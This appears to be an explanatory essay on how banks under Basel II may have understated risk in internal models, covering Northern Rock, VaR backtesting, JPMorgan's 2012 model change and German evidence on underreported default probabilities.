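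German supervisors' strongest threat was therefore to refuse to approve a model, because the bank lost the whole saving for as long as the refusal lasted. Once they had approved a model, they usually dealt with problems by having the bank adjust it.

Edward Simpson Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, applied this kind of reasoning to Basel II in 2004. A bank gains from misreporting its risk only if it understates it, so inspections do the most good where reported risk is low. Supervisors naturally tend to spend their time on the banks that look riskiest instead.

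The calculation assumes that an inspector can tell an understatement from an honest estimate, but often the inspector can't. Suppose the true PD is 1% and a bank builds three models, each unbiased but typically off by 0.2 percentage points. If the bank submits the model with the lowest PD, that PD will average 0.83%, or about 0.69% if the bank chooses from ten models. An inspector who examines only the submitted model will find a sound method, reasonable data and no lie to punish. To see the bias, the inspector would have to know about the models the bank discarded.

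Economists later studied this choice between models. Jean-Edouard Colliard concluded that capital requirements should respond less to reported risk than they would if supervisors could see the true risk, because a bank with less to gain from understating its risk needs less auditing. Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz pointed out that a bank may build fewer models, and so learn less about its own risks, if it expects its supervisor to find them all. Behn and colleagues draw on an argument by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a crude rule can work better than a precise one when enforcement is weak.

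### Northern Rock

In Britain, the FSA approved Northern Rock's models less than three months before the bank suffered a run. Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in north-east England that had grown fast by borrowing in the markets. Retail deposits funded only about 12% of its growth in 2006, while sales of mortgage-backed securities and similar bonds funded more than two thirds. Early in 2006, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three.

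The FSA approved Northern Rock's use of IRB at the end of June 2007. In QIS-4, the median bank's IRB risk weight for ordinary mortgages was about 16%, compared with 50% under Basel I. At 16%, a lender needs about £1.3 million of capital for every £100 million of mortgages, instead of £4 million. In late July, Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30% and said it expected to have surplus capital for the next three to four years.

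Northern Rock's share price had been falling since February, and in June the bank had warned that its profits were suffering because the market interest rates it paid were out of line with the Bank of England's base rate. In August, investors largely stopped buying mortgage-backed securities, and Northern Rock could not replace the money it had raised by selling them. It turned to the Bank of England for emergency support, and on Friday 14 September depositors began queuing outside its branches. The run lasted until the following Monday, when the government promised to guarantee deposits. Northern Rock cancelled the dividend, and the government nationalised the bank in early 2008.

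Northern Rock failed because it ran out of cash, and the IRB formula took no account of how a bank funded its loans. The bank could have estimated every PD correctly and still have been unable to renew its borrowing. The dividend did not drain its cash either, because the bank never paid it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) dealt with the Basel II approval and the regulation of liquidity under separate headings. The committee held the directors mainly responsible for the failure because they had pursued a "reckless business model" that depended too much on market funding.

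The September run does not show that the model was right either. Depositors left before many borrowers had defaulted, so the run did not test the bank's estimated probabilities of default. A fast-growing lender's default record is also a weak basis for approval, because many of its loans are too new to show how they will perform. By approving the model, the supervisor signalled to the bank's managers that they could safely pay out more to shareholders, just as the bank's funding was becoming less secure.

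In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of an internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reports that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about how changing markets threatened its business, that the supervisors' own managers had not checked the quality of their work, and that too few people had been assigned to the bank. There were no records of some key meetings, according to Risk.net's *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. The FSA admitted that it had not challenged the bank's board rigorously enough on the risks of its business model, though it said the main failure was the board's.

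An opinion article in Emirates 24/7 claimed that Basel II itself had distracted the FSA. Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, suggested more cautiously that the work of adopting the new rules might have taken attention away from basic principles. The audit's finding about staffing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the FSA had judged the bank to be safe. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

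## Checking a bank's estimates against what happened

Once a bank was using its own model, its supervisor could compare the model's estimates with actual results. For trading positions this took little time. A bank that estimates its one-day VaR every evening finds out the next evening whether it lost more, and after a year it has about 250 comparisons. Bankers call this backtesting, and they call a day when the loss exceeds VaR an exception. A correct 99% model should produce two or three exceptions a year.

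### The rule of 1996

Many banks already backtested their models when the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made the practice part of the capital rules. Every quarter, a bank had to count its exceptions over the previous twelve months. The count placed the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and set its multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance with a correct 99% model | Chance with a model that has twice as many exceptions |
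|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

A bank with a steady one-day VaR of €10 million would need €94.9 million of capital in the green zone, €107.5 million with five exceptions and €126.5 million in the red zone. The Committee set the increases to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's VaR covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so restoring the standard means raising the multiplier from three to about 3.4.

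In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic. In the yellow zone, the supervisor could waive it if the bank showed that its model was sound. The bank might blame chance, an unexpected burst of volatility or losses on trades made during the day. An error in the model itself, such as an overseas office reporting its positions wrongly, was more serious, and the supervisor could then withdraw permission to use the model.

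The test used one-day VaR, although the capital requirement was based on ten-day VaR, because a large trading bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Even in one day, a bank earns fees and makes trades that its VaR does not cover, and steady fee income can hide losses that would show the model is bad. So the Committee urged banks to run the test twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions.

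### How much one year can reveal

The last two columns of the table come from the Committee's calculations. A bank with a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, which would put it in the yellow zone through bad luck. A bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

Suppose a supervisor oversees twenty banks, ten with correct models and ten with models that produce exceptions at twice the stated rate. On average, about thirteen banks will be green after a year, but about four of those, or a third, will have faulty models. About one bank with a correct model will be yellow. The supervisor still learns something from the results, because banks with correct models are more likely to be green.

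More data would make the test more reliable. Over four years, or 1,000 days, the yellow zone would start at 15 exceptions under the same method. A correct model would have an 8% chance of failing, and the faulty one only a 10% chance of passing. But a supervisor who waited four years would be testing a portfolio the bank no longer held, and perhaps a model it no longer used. The Committee wanted regular results and considered a weak test better than judgement alone.

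The weakness also affected banks' incentives. Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR is €10 million and it reports €8.8 million, the figure that losses exceed on 2% of days if results follow a bell curve. Its requirement starts at €84 million instead of €95 million. Once a full year of exceptions is counted, its multiplier will average 3.32, even if the supervisor applies every increase in the table. An honest bank's multiplier will average 3.05, because it will sometimes be unlucky. The understating bank therefore still needs only €93 million on average, compared with €96 million for the honest one. The increases would roughly cancel the advantage of understating if the supervisor were sure to catch the bank, but this bank has a good chance of staying in the green zone.

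The zones also did not depend on the size of a loss. A loss of twice VaR and a loss of ten times VaR each counted as one exception, though the Committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger one when deciding what to do.

### Models that overstated risk

The first studies of banks' actual results found few exceptions. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used confidential daily figures from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions in 3,640 bank-days, but the banks had 16. At four of the six, the average reported VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on one day in a hundred.

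Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank's largest daily loss in those months was about ten times its average VaR for the period. That bank had only three exceptions in the whole sample, so it would have stayed in the Committee's green zone throughout.

Berkowitz and O'Brien then built a much simpler model for comparison. It ignored the banks' positions and forecast each day's possible loss from the bank's past profits and losses, giving more weight to recent ones. On average it set a lower VaR than the banks did, yet its largest misses were about the same size as theirs. It also reacted faster when markets turned in August 1998. For four of the five banks that had exceptions in those months, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% compared with the three months before, while the banks'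 own VaR changed by between −20% and +30%.

They suggested several reasons why the banks' figures were too high in ordinary times. Reported profits included fees, which VaR left out. When they deducted each bank's average profit as a crude allowance for fees, exceptions rose to about 1% of days on average, although the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Some banks calculated VaR separately for different parts of their business. The rules required them to add the results, which ignored the chance that a gain in one part would offset a loss in another. The backtest also penalized only a VaR that was too low, so a bank with little confidence in its model had a reason to set the figure high.

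Canadian banks were even more cautious. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, took daily figures from the annual reports of the six largest. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when they expected 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and a failure to allow fully for diversification.

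The years after 2002 were mostly calm, and a year without exceptions is little evidence of how a model will do in a crisis. Supervisors could still have found these results reassuring, since banks that feared a higher requirement were apparently holding more capital than they had to.

### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

The calm ended in the summer of 2007. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, counted 29 exceptions that year and 50 in 2008, according to its annual reports. Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35. A correct model would have produced about five at each bank over the two years.

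*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) allows a wider comparison. It uses quarterly reports to list the highest number of exceptions that each bank reported in any one quarter between 2002 and 2013.

| Bank | Most exceptions in one quarter |
|---|---|
| UBS | 25 |
| Deutsche Bank | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 11 |
| Bank of America | 10 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5 |
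| Royal Bank of Canada | 4 |

A correct model would average about 0.6 exceptions a quarter, but four of these six banks had at least ten, enough to reach the red zone, in a single quarter. Five large Canadian banks did better overall. Chen and Zheng, in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, counted 47 exceptions at these banks during the crisis, against 43 expected, though the individual banks' results varied. The Canadian banks' earlier caution may have protected them.

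The multiplier stopped rising at ten exceptions, so a bank with fifty had the same multiplier as a bank with ten. The highest multiplier raised the capital requirement by a third, but that requirement was based on a VaR that was too low, and the increase came after the losses.

UBS told its shareholders in April 2008 how it had lost $18.7 billion on American residential mortgages in 2007. Roughly half of the loss came from the top slices of collateralised debt obligations. Banks made these securities by pooling mortgage bonds and dividing the income into slices, with the top slice the last to lose money. For many of these positions, UBS bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses. It then considered them fully hedged and assigned them a VaR of zero. Its VaR calculations also used five years of data from a period when the American housing market was mostly growing.

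These positions could not fail a backtest while the top slices held their value, however many billions UBS had bought, because a position with no VaR and no losses causes no exceptions. The count of exceptions revealed a problem only once prices were already falling. To find the error earlier, someone at the bank or its supervisor would have had to ask what would happen to the hedge if losses went beyond 4%.

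The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had recommended backtesting parts of the trading book separately as one way to trace such problems. Results for the whole bank may look acceptable while one desk's model fails repeatedly, because profits elsewhere cover its losses. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in a version effective from January 2022, includes backtesting for individual trading desks. Desk-level backtesting would not have helped with a desk whose positions had shown no losses yet.

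The same pattern appeared in the daily figures that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the years before June 2007 with the crisis that followed. In the earlier years, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on one day in a hundred. During the crisis, every bank had exceptions on significantly more than 1% of days, and the exceptions came in clusters. Three of the banks' models improved as the crisis went on, but the other two banks raised their VaR very slowly despite continuing large losses.

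Most of these banks estimated VaR by applying past price changes to their current positions. They used between one and five years of history, about three on average, and updated the data with an average delay of about a month. As the Committee had warned in 1996, VaR based on a long history was slow to respond. Later rules required a second VaR based on a period of severe stress.

### Slow models or deliberate understatement

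Slow data can explain why banks' VaR was too low in the crisis even if no bank tried to deceive its supervisor. Begley and colleagues examined whether banks had also understated their risk to save capital. Their main sample had 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013.

Their method relies on the fact that a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed VaR on one day in a hundred. If losses exceed VaR more often when a bank is short of capital, its VaR has become less accurate, whatever risks it is taking. They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so that a generally poor model or a market-wide shock would not produce the result.

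They found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity, measured as a share of its assets, preceded about 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They estimated that this corresponded to understating VaR by about 20%, which would cut the bank's capital requirement for trading by a fifth. The link was stronger at banks with large trading books and at banks whose share price had recently fallen, and it was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman's failure.

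The saving mattered more to some banks than to others. In 2008 the trading requirement ranged from 0.9% to 13.3% of the sample banks' core capital, averaging 4.1%. On average it equalled about half of what the banks paid in dividends.

There may be an innocent explanation, which is that the banks least prepared for the crisis both lost equity and had the worst models. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between green and yellow. A bank with four exceptions in the past three quarters will probably end the next one in yellow, so further exceptions matter less to it than to a bank that can still stay green. They argued that a bank's incentive changes suddenly between three exceptions and four, while its modelling skill is unlikely to.

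Banks below the boundary averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 2.38 for those above it. The researchers looked for similar jumps at other numbers of exceptions and found nothing meaningful. They also found some sign that VaR responded less to past market volatility at banks short of equity than at better-capitalised banks, as it would if weaker banks chose their data to keep the figure down.

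This is good evidence of a connection between low capital and inaccurate VaR, but weaker evidence that banks understated their risk on purpose. Only 24 observations were in the yellow group. Exceptions also tend to cluster, so a bank with several recent ones should expect more, even if it is honest. When Begley and colleagues controlled for the previous quarter's exceptions, the estimated effect of equity fell by about 25%, though it remained significant. When they left out the crisis and compared each bank with itself over time and with other banks in the same period, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

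Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. The rules allowed all of these choices.

The studies are consistent once we account for the periods they cover. In calm years, VaR came out too high because banks left out fees, added up separate figures and wanted to avoid a penalty. Most banks also had enough capital that they would have gained little by lowering their requirement. When markets turned, VaR based on calm years became too low. Capital also became scarce, so banks had the most reason to understate risk when the models were already failing. The banks studied by Begley and colleagues averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to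 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Over the whole period these errors nearly cancel out, giving an average of 0.54, close to the 0.63 that a correct model would produce.

A supervisor who looked only at the long average would therefore have judged the models accurate. The Committee's calculations also assume that an exception on one day does not make an exception the next day more likely, but the clusters of 1998 and 2007 show that this was wrong. Begley and colleagues proposed comparing each bank's exceptions with those of other banks in the same quarter. If every bank has ten, the cause is probably the market, but a bank that has 25 when others have five needs to explain the difference.

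### JPMorgan changes its model

A bank can also deal with an inconvenient VaR by replacing the model. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes an example. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, built a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

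In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its internal limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit instead of telling its traders to reduce their positions, while the office hurried through approval of a new VaR model its staff had been developing. When the new model came into use at the end of January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without any sales. The portfolio tripled from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

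Staff ran the new model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan's routine reports to its supervisor, the OCC, mentioned both the breached limit and the coming model, and the subcommittee criticised the agency for failing to follow up. A backtest could not have helped much at that point, because a model needs months of results before its exceptions mean anything. But the OCC already had a better warning, because the old and new models gave very different figures for the same positions on the same day. It could have asked the bank to explain the difference and to keep reporting both figures until the new model had a record.

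A change that halves a portfolio's measured risk deserves more checking if it comes while the portfolio is over its limit, as it did here. Changing a model does not prove bad faith, and a bank that keeps an outdated one will also misjudge its risk.

### Why loan estimates are harder to test

Even the weak test for trading books used 250 results a year. A bank's estimated probability of default for a group of borrowers covers a whole year, so supervisors get only one default rate a year to compare with it. Borrowers also tend to default together in recessions, so a supervisor learns much less from a thousand loans in one year than from a thousand independent trials.

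Under the formula that Basel II used for company loans, a bank's borrowers look safer than they are in most years. Suppose a bank has a very large number of loans to companies whose true average probability of default is 1% a year. The formula implies that in half of all years, fewer than 0.5% of them default. The average reaches 1% only because a few years have far more defaults. In the worst year in twenty, 3.7% or more default.

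Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%, and the supervisor is willing to object to an honest bank in 10.8% of years, the same rate as under the 1996 backtest. The supervisor should then object whenever more than about 1.2% of borrowers default, which would happen in only one year in four. By comparison, a trading model that produces twice the stated number of exceptions would leave the green zone in 56% of years.

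| | Trading model | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the bank's estimate | Losses exceed VaR twice as often as stated | Companies default twice as often as stated |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Chance of catching the error in a year | 56% | 25% |

The supervisor would wait four years on average for a year bad enough to expose the bank, and in that time more than a third of honest banks would face at least one false alarm. The calculation also makes the test look better than it is, because it assumes the bank has so many borrowers that luck with individual companies averages out. A real bank with a few hundred large borrowers would have noisier results. If borrowers' fortunes depended less on the economy than the formula assumes, the test would be stronger, but a supervisor cannot observe that dependence directly and needs records of several recessions to estimate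 it.

A bank that reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% and then sees 2% of its borrowers default can say that PD is an average over good and bad years, and that this was a bad one. The supervisor would need a long record to test that claim, and the banks in the American trial of 2004 often had less than five years of data.

Large banks and the governments of rich countries default so rarely that a bank may see no defaults among them for decades, and any low PD fits its record. LGD estimates take even longer to check, because a bank learns its loss on a defaulted loan only after it has sold the collateral or finished with the bankruptcy court, which can take years. Loans that borrowers repay provide no evidence about LGD.

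## Comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower

Large companies often borrow from several banks, so a supervisor can find doubtful estimates by comparing the banks' figures, without waiting for defaults. If two banks report very different probabilities of default for the same company on the same date, at least one of them must be wrong.

PD suits the comparison because it describes the borrower rather than the loan. Behn and colleagues explain that loan contracts usually contain cross-default clauses, under which a company that defaults on one loan defaults on all of them. Different banks' PDs for the same company should therefore be about the same. Their LGDs can rightly differ, because one bank may hold a mortgage over the company's factory while another holds no security.

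Where banks share few borrowers, a supervisor can send them all the same list of loans, called a test portfolio, and ask each bank for its estimates. Suppose Bank A's company loans have an average risk weight of 40% and Bank B's have 60%. Bank A may have lent to safer companies, or it may estimate lower risk for the same companies. If the two banks then assign the same hundred companies average risk weights of 45% and 55%, differences in their estimates explain about half of the 20-point gap and their choice of borrowers explains the rest. The exercise does not show which bank is right, and it cannot reveal a mistake that every bank makes.

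The Basel Committee published a large comparison of banks' risk weights in 2013. According to Behn and colleagues, the committee found that modelling choices had a considerable effect and that estimates varied widely even for the same loans. The American agencies had seen such variation in their 2004 trial run. Matthew Plosser and João Santos also studied American syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, in a 2014 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on banks' incentives and the quality of their risk models. Behn and colleagues cite the report as confirming their own results in a different setting.

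Disagreement between banks is not enough to show a motive, so a researcher needs cases in which the estimate affects required capital at one bank but not at another. Germany's gradual move to IRB produced thousands of such cases.

### Two loans to one company

From 2008, German banks had to give the Bundesbank, the central bank, the probability of default (PD), risk weight, collateral and losses for each company that owed them at least €1.5 million. The 45 banks that had chosen the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach reported PDs for all their company loans, including those in portfolios that supervisors had not yet approved for IRB. The standardised approach still set the capital requirement for loans in unapproved portfolios, so a bank could not lower that requirement by reporting a low PD.

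Behn and colleagues used the reports for 2008 to 2012, which gave them 237,985 yearly observations of IRB loans and 59,000 of waiting loans. They compared each PD with the share of loans that defaulted over the following year.

| Year | IRB loans: average PD | IRB loans: defaults | Waiting loans: average PD | Waiting loans: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
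| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Banks reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) for IRB loans than for waiting loans in every year, yet the IRB loans defaulted more often. Defaults on IRB loans also exceeded the banks' estimates in all five years, during both the recession and the recovery. Under the Basel formula's assumptions, defaults should exceed a correct PD of about 1.7% in only one year in three. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so five such years in a row are less surprising than if the years were independent, but it is hard to attribute all five to bad luck.

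The two groups may have contained different kinds of companies, so the researchers looked at companies that had an IRB loan from one bank and a waiting loan from another in the same year. The PD on the IRB loan was 22% to 29% lower than on the waiting loan. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09. These amounts include the scaling factor of 1.06.

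An early version of the study, from 2015, put the gap at 22% to 45%. The higher figure came from comparing all IRB loans with all waiting loans, regardless of borrower. Roughly half of that gap disappears when the loans compared are to the same borrower, so a supervisor who had looked only at banks' average PDs would have attributed too much of the gap to their models.

In the 2015 version, Behn and colleagues compared the risk weights of IRB loans with the fixed weights of the standardised approach and found them 13 to 15 percentage points lower for the same company. But the Basel Committee had meant IRB to require somewhat less capital. To exclude that intended difference, the 2021 version calculated what the IRB formula would have given for the waiting loans, using the PDs that banks had reported for them. The gap fell to about 6.5 points, which is the better measure.

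Losses differed much less than risk weights. Banks wrote off an average of 0.51% of IRB loans and 0.49% of waiting loans, and for the same company the difference was small and barely significant. These were first write-offs, and about a third of the defaulted loans had no loss figure. After banks later corrected their losses for whole portfolios, IRB portfolios had lost 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points more. Part of that gap may reflect different borrowers, because the comparison is between portfolios rather than loans to the same company. Even by the first write-offs, IRB loans did not lose less than waiting loans, although they required less capital.

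The study's conclusions became narrower over time. In 2015 Behn and colleagues wrote that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. In their 2022 *Journal of Finance* article, they conclude that banks systematically underreported risk and "optimized" the rules to lower their capital requirements. The evidence fits the later conclusion better, because a low PD shows that a bank holds too little capital against a loan, not that the bank made a riskier loan than it otherwise would have.

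### Where understatement saved the most

If banks were trying to save capital, they should have understated PDs most on loans to the safest companies, because the IRB curve is steepest at low PDs and a lower PD saves the most capital there. Among companies with below-median PDs, banks reported a PD about 30% lower on the IRB loan than another bank did on a waiting loan to the same company. For the other companies, the gap was about 12%.

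Behn and colleagues also divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and worked out how much capital each group would have needed if banks had used its actual default rate.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults, as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, from reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
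| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

The €34.7 billion probably overstates the banks' bias, for two reasons. Even if every bank's errors were honest and random, the loans with the lowest reported PDs would include many that banks had rated too favourably by chance, so their defaults would exceed the estimates. The calculation also treats five years that included a recession as typical. Correcting for either would lower the figure but would not make the banks' PDs right. Random error alone would have led banks to overestimate defaults in the riskiest group, but they underestimated them there too.

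Banks short of capital also had more to gain from low estimates. When several banks had IRB loans to the same company in the same year, those with lower capital ratios reported lower PDs. Banks with ratios up to 9.9% underestimated defaults significantly, while those above 16.7% overestimated them. If weak banks were simply worse at judging risk, which is also possible for the VaR models, their errors should go in both directions.

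Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. Banks that earned most of their income from lending reported lower PDs for the same company than banks with large investment banking businesses. The pattern was also weaker for the 0.1% of companies that had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the agency's. However, larger IRB banks reported higher PDs than smaller ones. The researchers had made no firm prediction about size, but they suggest that large banks might have saved capital in other ways, such as through their LGDs or trading models.

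### What the banks charged

A bank might have reported a low probability of default (PD) because it thought the company was safe. The interest rate it charged offers a way to test this, because a bank that underestimates a borrower's risk when setting the rate loses its own money.

The Bundesbank's register did not include interest rates, so the researchers estimated them. They inferred each loan's repayment schedule from its size in successive quarters, then found the rates that would produce the company's total interest payments for the year. They had the true rates for a small number of loans, and their estimates matched these closely.

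The average interest rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on waiting loans. In the 2015 version, the same company paid about one percentage point more on its IRB loan than on its waiting loan, and about two points more when the researchers also allowed for differences between banks. So the banks reported lower PDs on the loans they charged more for. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of what they told supervisors.

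This is the strongest evidence that banks knew their PDs were too low, but it is weaker than the evidence that the PDs were too low. The comparison within companies uses only 1,677 observations. The same company is also equally likely to default on both loans, so a difference between the interest rates its two banks charge cannot come from a difference in its true probability of default. One bank may have charged more because it believed the company was riskier, because it expected to recover less after a default, or because the company could not easily borrow elsewhere.

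The interest rate gap also seems too large to reflect default risk alone. If a bank loses 45% of a defaulted loan, one extra percentage point of interest pays for about 2.2 extra percentage points of defaults a year. IRB loans defaulted only 0.2 to 0.6 points more often than waiting loans. The 2015 version answered the objection about market power by pointing out that banks understated PDs most where doing so saved them the most capital. That supports the claim about PDs but does not explain the interest rates. The rates make it hard to believe that banks thought these borrowers unusually safe, but do not show how much risk the banks had knowingly left out.

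Higher interest could make up for a bank's lower capital only if the bank kept the extra income. During these years, the IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders, while the banks that stayed on the standardised approach kept all of theirs and raised more capital from outside.

### More estimates, lower risk weights

Some of the 45 banks used the foundation version of IRB, and others used the advanced version, which let them estimate LGD as well as PD. If discretion was the problem, it should have been worse under the advanced version.

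| | Foundation, 2008 | Advanced, 2008 | Foundation, 2012 | Advanced, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.00% | 1.93% | 1.27% | 1.92% |
| Defaults in the following year | 2.18% | 3.70% | 2.15% | 2.17% |
| Average risk weight | 53.9% | 52.7% | 55.1% | 43.0% |
| Losses | 0.49% | 0.89% | 0.33% | 0.43% |

By 2012, banks on the advanced version were reporting PDs close to the actual default rate. Yet their average risk weight had fallen by almost ten points, to well below that of the foundation banks, even though the foundation banks' borrowers had lower PDs. The lower risk weights must have come mostly from the estimates that only the advanced banks could make, such as LGD. If those estimates had been right, the advanced banks would have lost less on their loans than the foundation banks, but they lost more. On these averages, they lost about €1.00 in 2012 for every €100 of risk-weighted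 assets, compared with €0.60 for the foundation banks.

A supervisor who checked only PDs would therefore have thought the advanced banks' models were better. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks preferred to understate LGD because supervisors would find it harder to catch, which fits with how long it takes to learn what a bank finally recovers. They also report that the differences between the two versions were usually not statistically significant once they controlled for both the company and the bank. There were too few loans for a proper test, so this part of the study is only suggestive.

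### Explanations that need no bad faith

Banks chose which portfolios to submit first, but even if they started with the safest ones, that cannot explain the gap for companies that appear in both groups, or why IRB loans defaulted more often. The approved models were better at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not, so the order of approval should, if anything, have made the IRB estimates look good.

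A subtler form of selection fits the data better. A bank could have submitted a model whose PDs were too low for safe companies and too high for risky ones. Its average PD would match its average default rate, so it would pass a supervisor's test, but it would still save capital because required capital rises faster with PD for safe companies than for risky ones. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it can be only part of the explanation because the approved models' PDs were also too low on average.

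The loans awaiting approval may also have been a poor benchmark. A bank might have reported cautiously high PDs for them to impress its supervisor, which would have widened the gap even if it reported its IRB estimates honestly. Behn and colleagues reply that such caution would only have delayed approval, which required accurate estimates, and that the supervisors they spoke to had seen no sign of it. They also argue that caution would not explain why the gap was widest at low PDs.

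The yearly figures partly support the objection. From 2009 on, banks overestimated defaults on waiting loans by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and in 2010 this accounted for three quarters of the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The figures do not prove that banks were being cautious, because models with no deliberate caution would also overestimate defaults in a recovery, when they rely on data from worse years. The objection also does not affect the comparison of estimated and actual defaults on IRB loans, which needs no benchmark.

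Another possibility is that approval made models too rigid by preventing banks from changing them freely. Interest rates might then have predicted defaults better simply because banks could still adjust them. The researchers reply that the mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under the advanced version, which gave banks more freedom. This argument works for risk weights but less well for estimated default probabilities, which were further below actual defaults at banks using the foundation version in each of the last three years.

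The hardest innocent explanation to dismiss is a form of "winner's curse". Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4%, and the truth is 1.0%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and will probably make the loan. The register then records 0.6%. Even though each bank's model is right on average, the PDs of the loans that banks make are too low.

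Several results fit this account. After the reform, IRB banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, with a larger increase for companies with low PDs. Banks underestimated defaults by more on loans made in the year after the reform took effect than on loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Waiting loans showed no such change. When a company's existing loan moved from the waiting group to the IRB group, its PD did not fall significantly, though it might have if banks had simply marked their estimates down.

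Behn and colleagues interpret the last finding differently. They argue that banks understated risk on new loans because supervisors had no earlier figure for comparison, whereas a sudden drop in the PDs of existing customers would have alerted them. A loan officer could do this by ignoring bad news that the model did not require, such as doubts about a company's managers. Their argument against the winner's curse depends heavily on interest rates, which are their least certain data. They reason that a bank that had honestly underestimated a borrower's risk would have charged it a lower rate.

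### Telling honest error from misreporting

The size of an error in a bank's risk model does not show whether the bank made an honest mistake or deliberately chose a favourable model. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its own models, should each have occurred once in 10^135 years. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, cites this example and asks how an outsider could tell the two causes apart.

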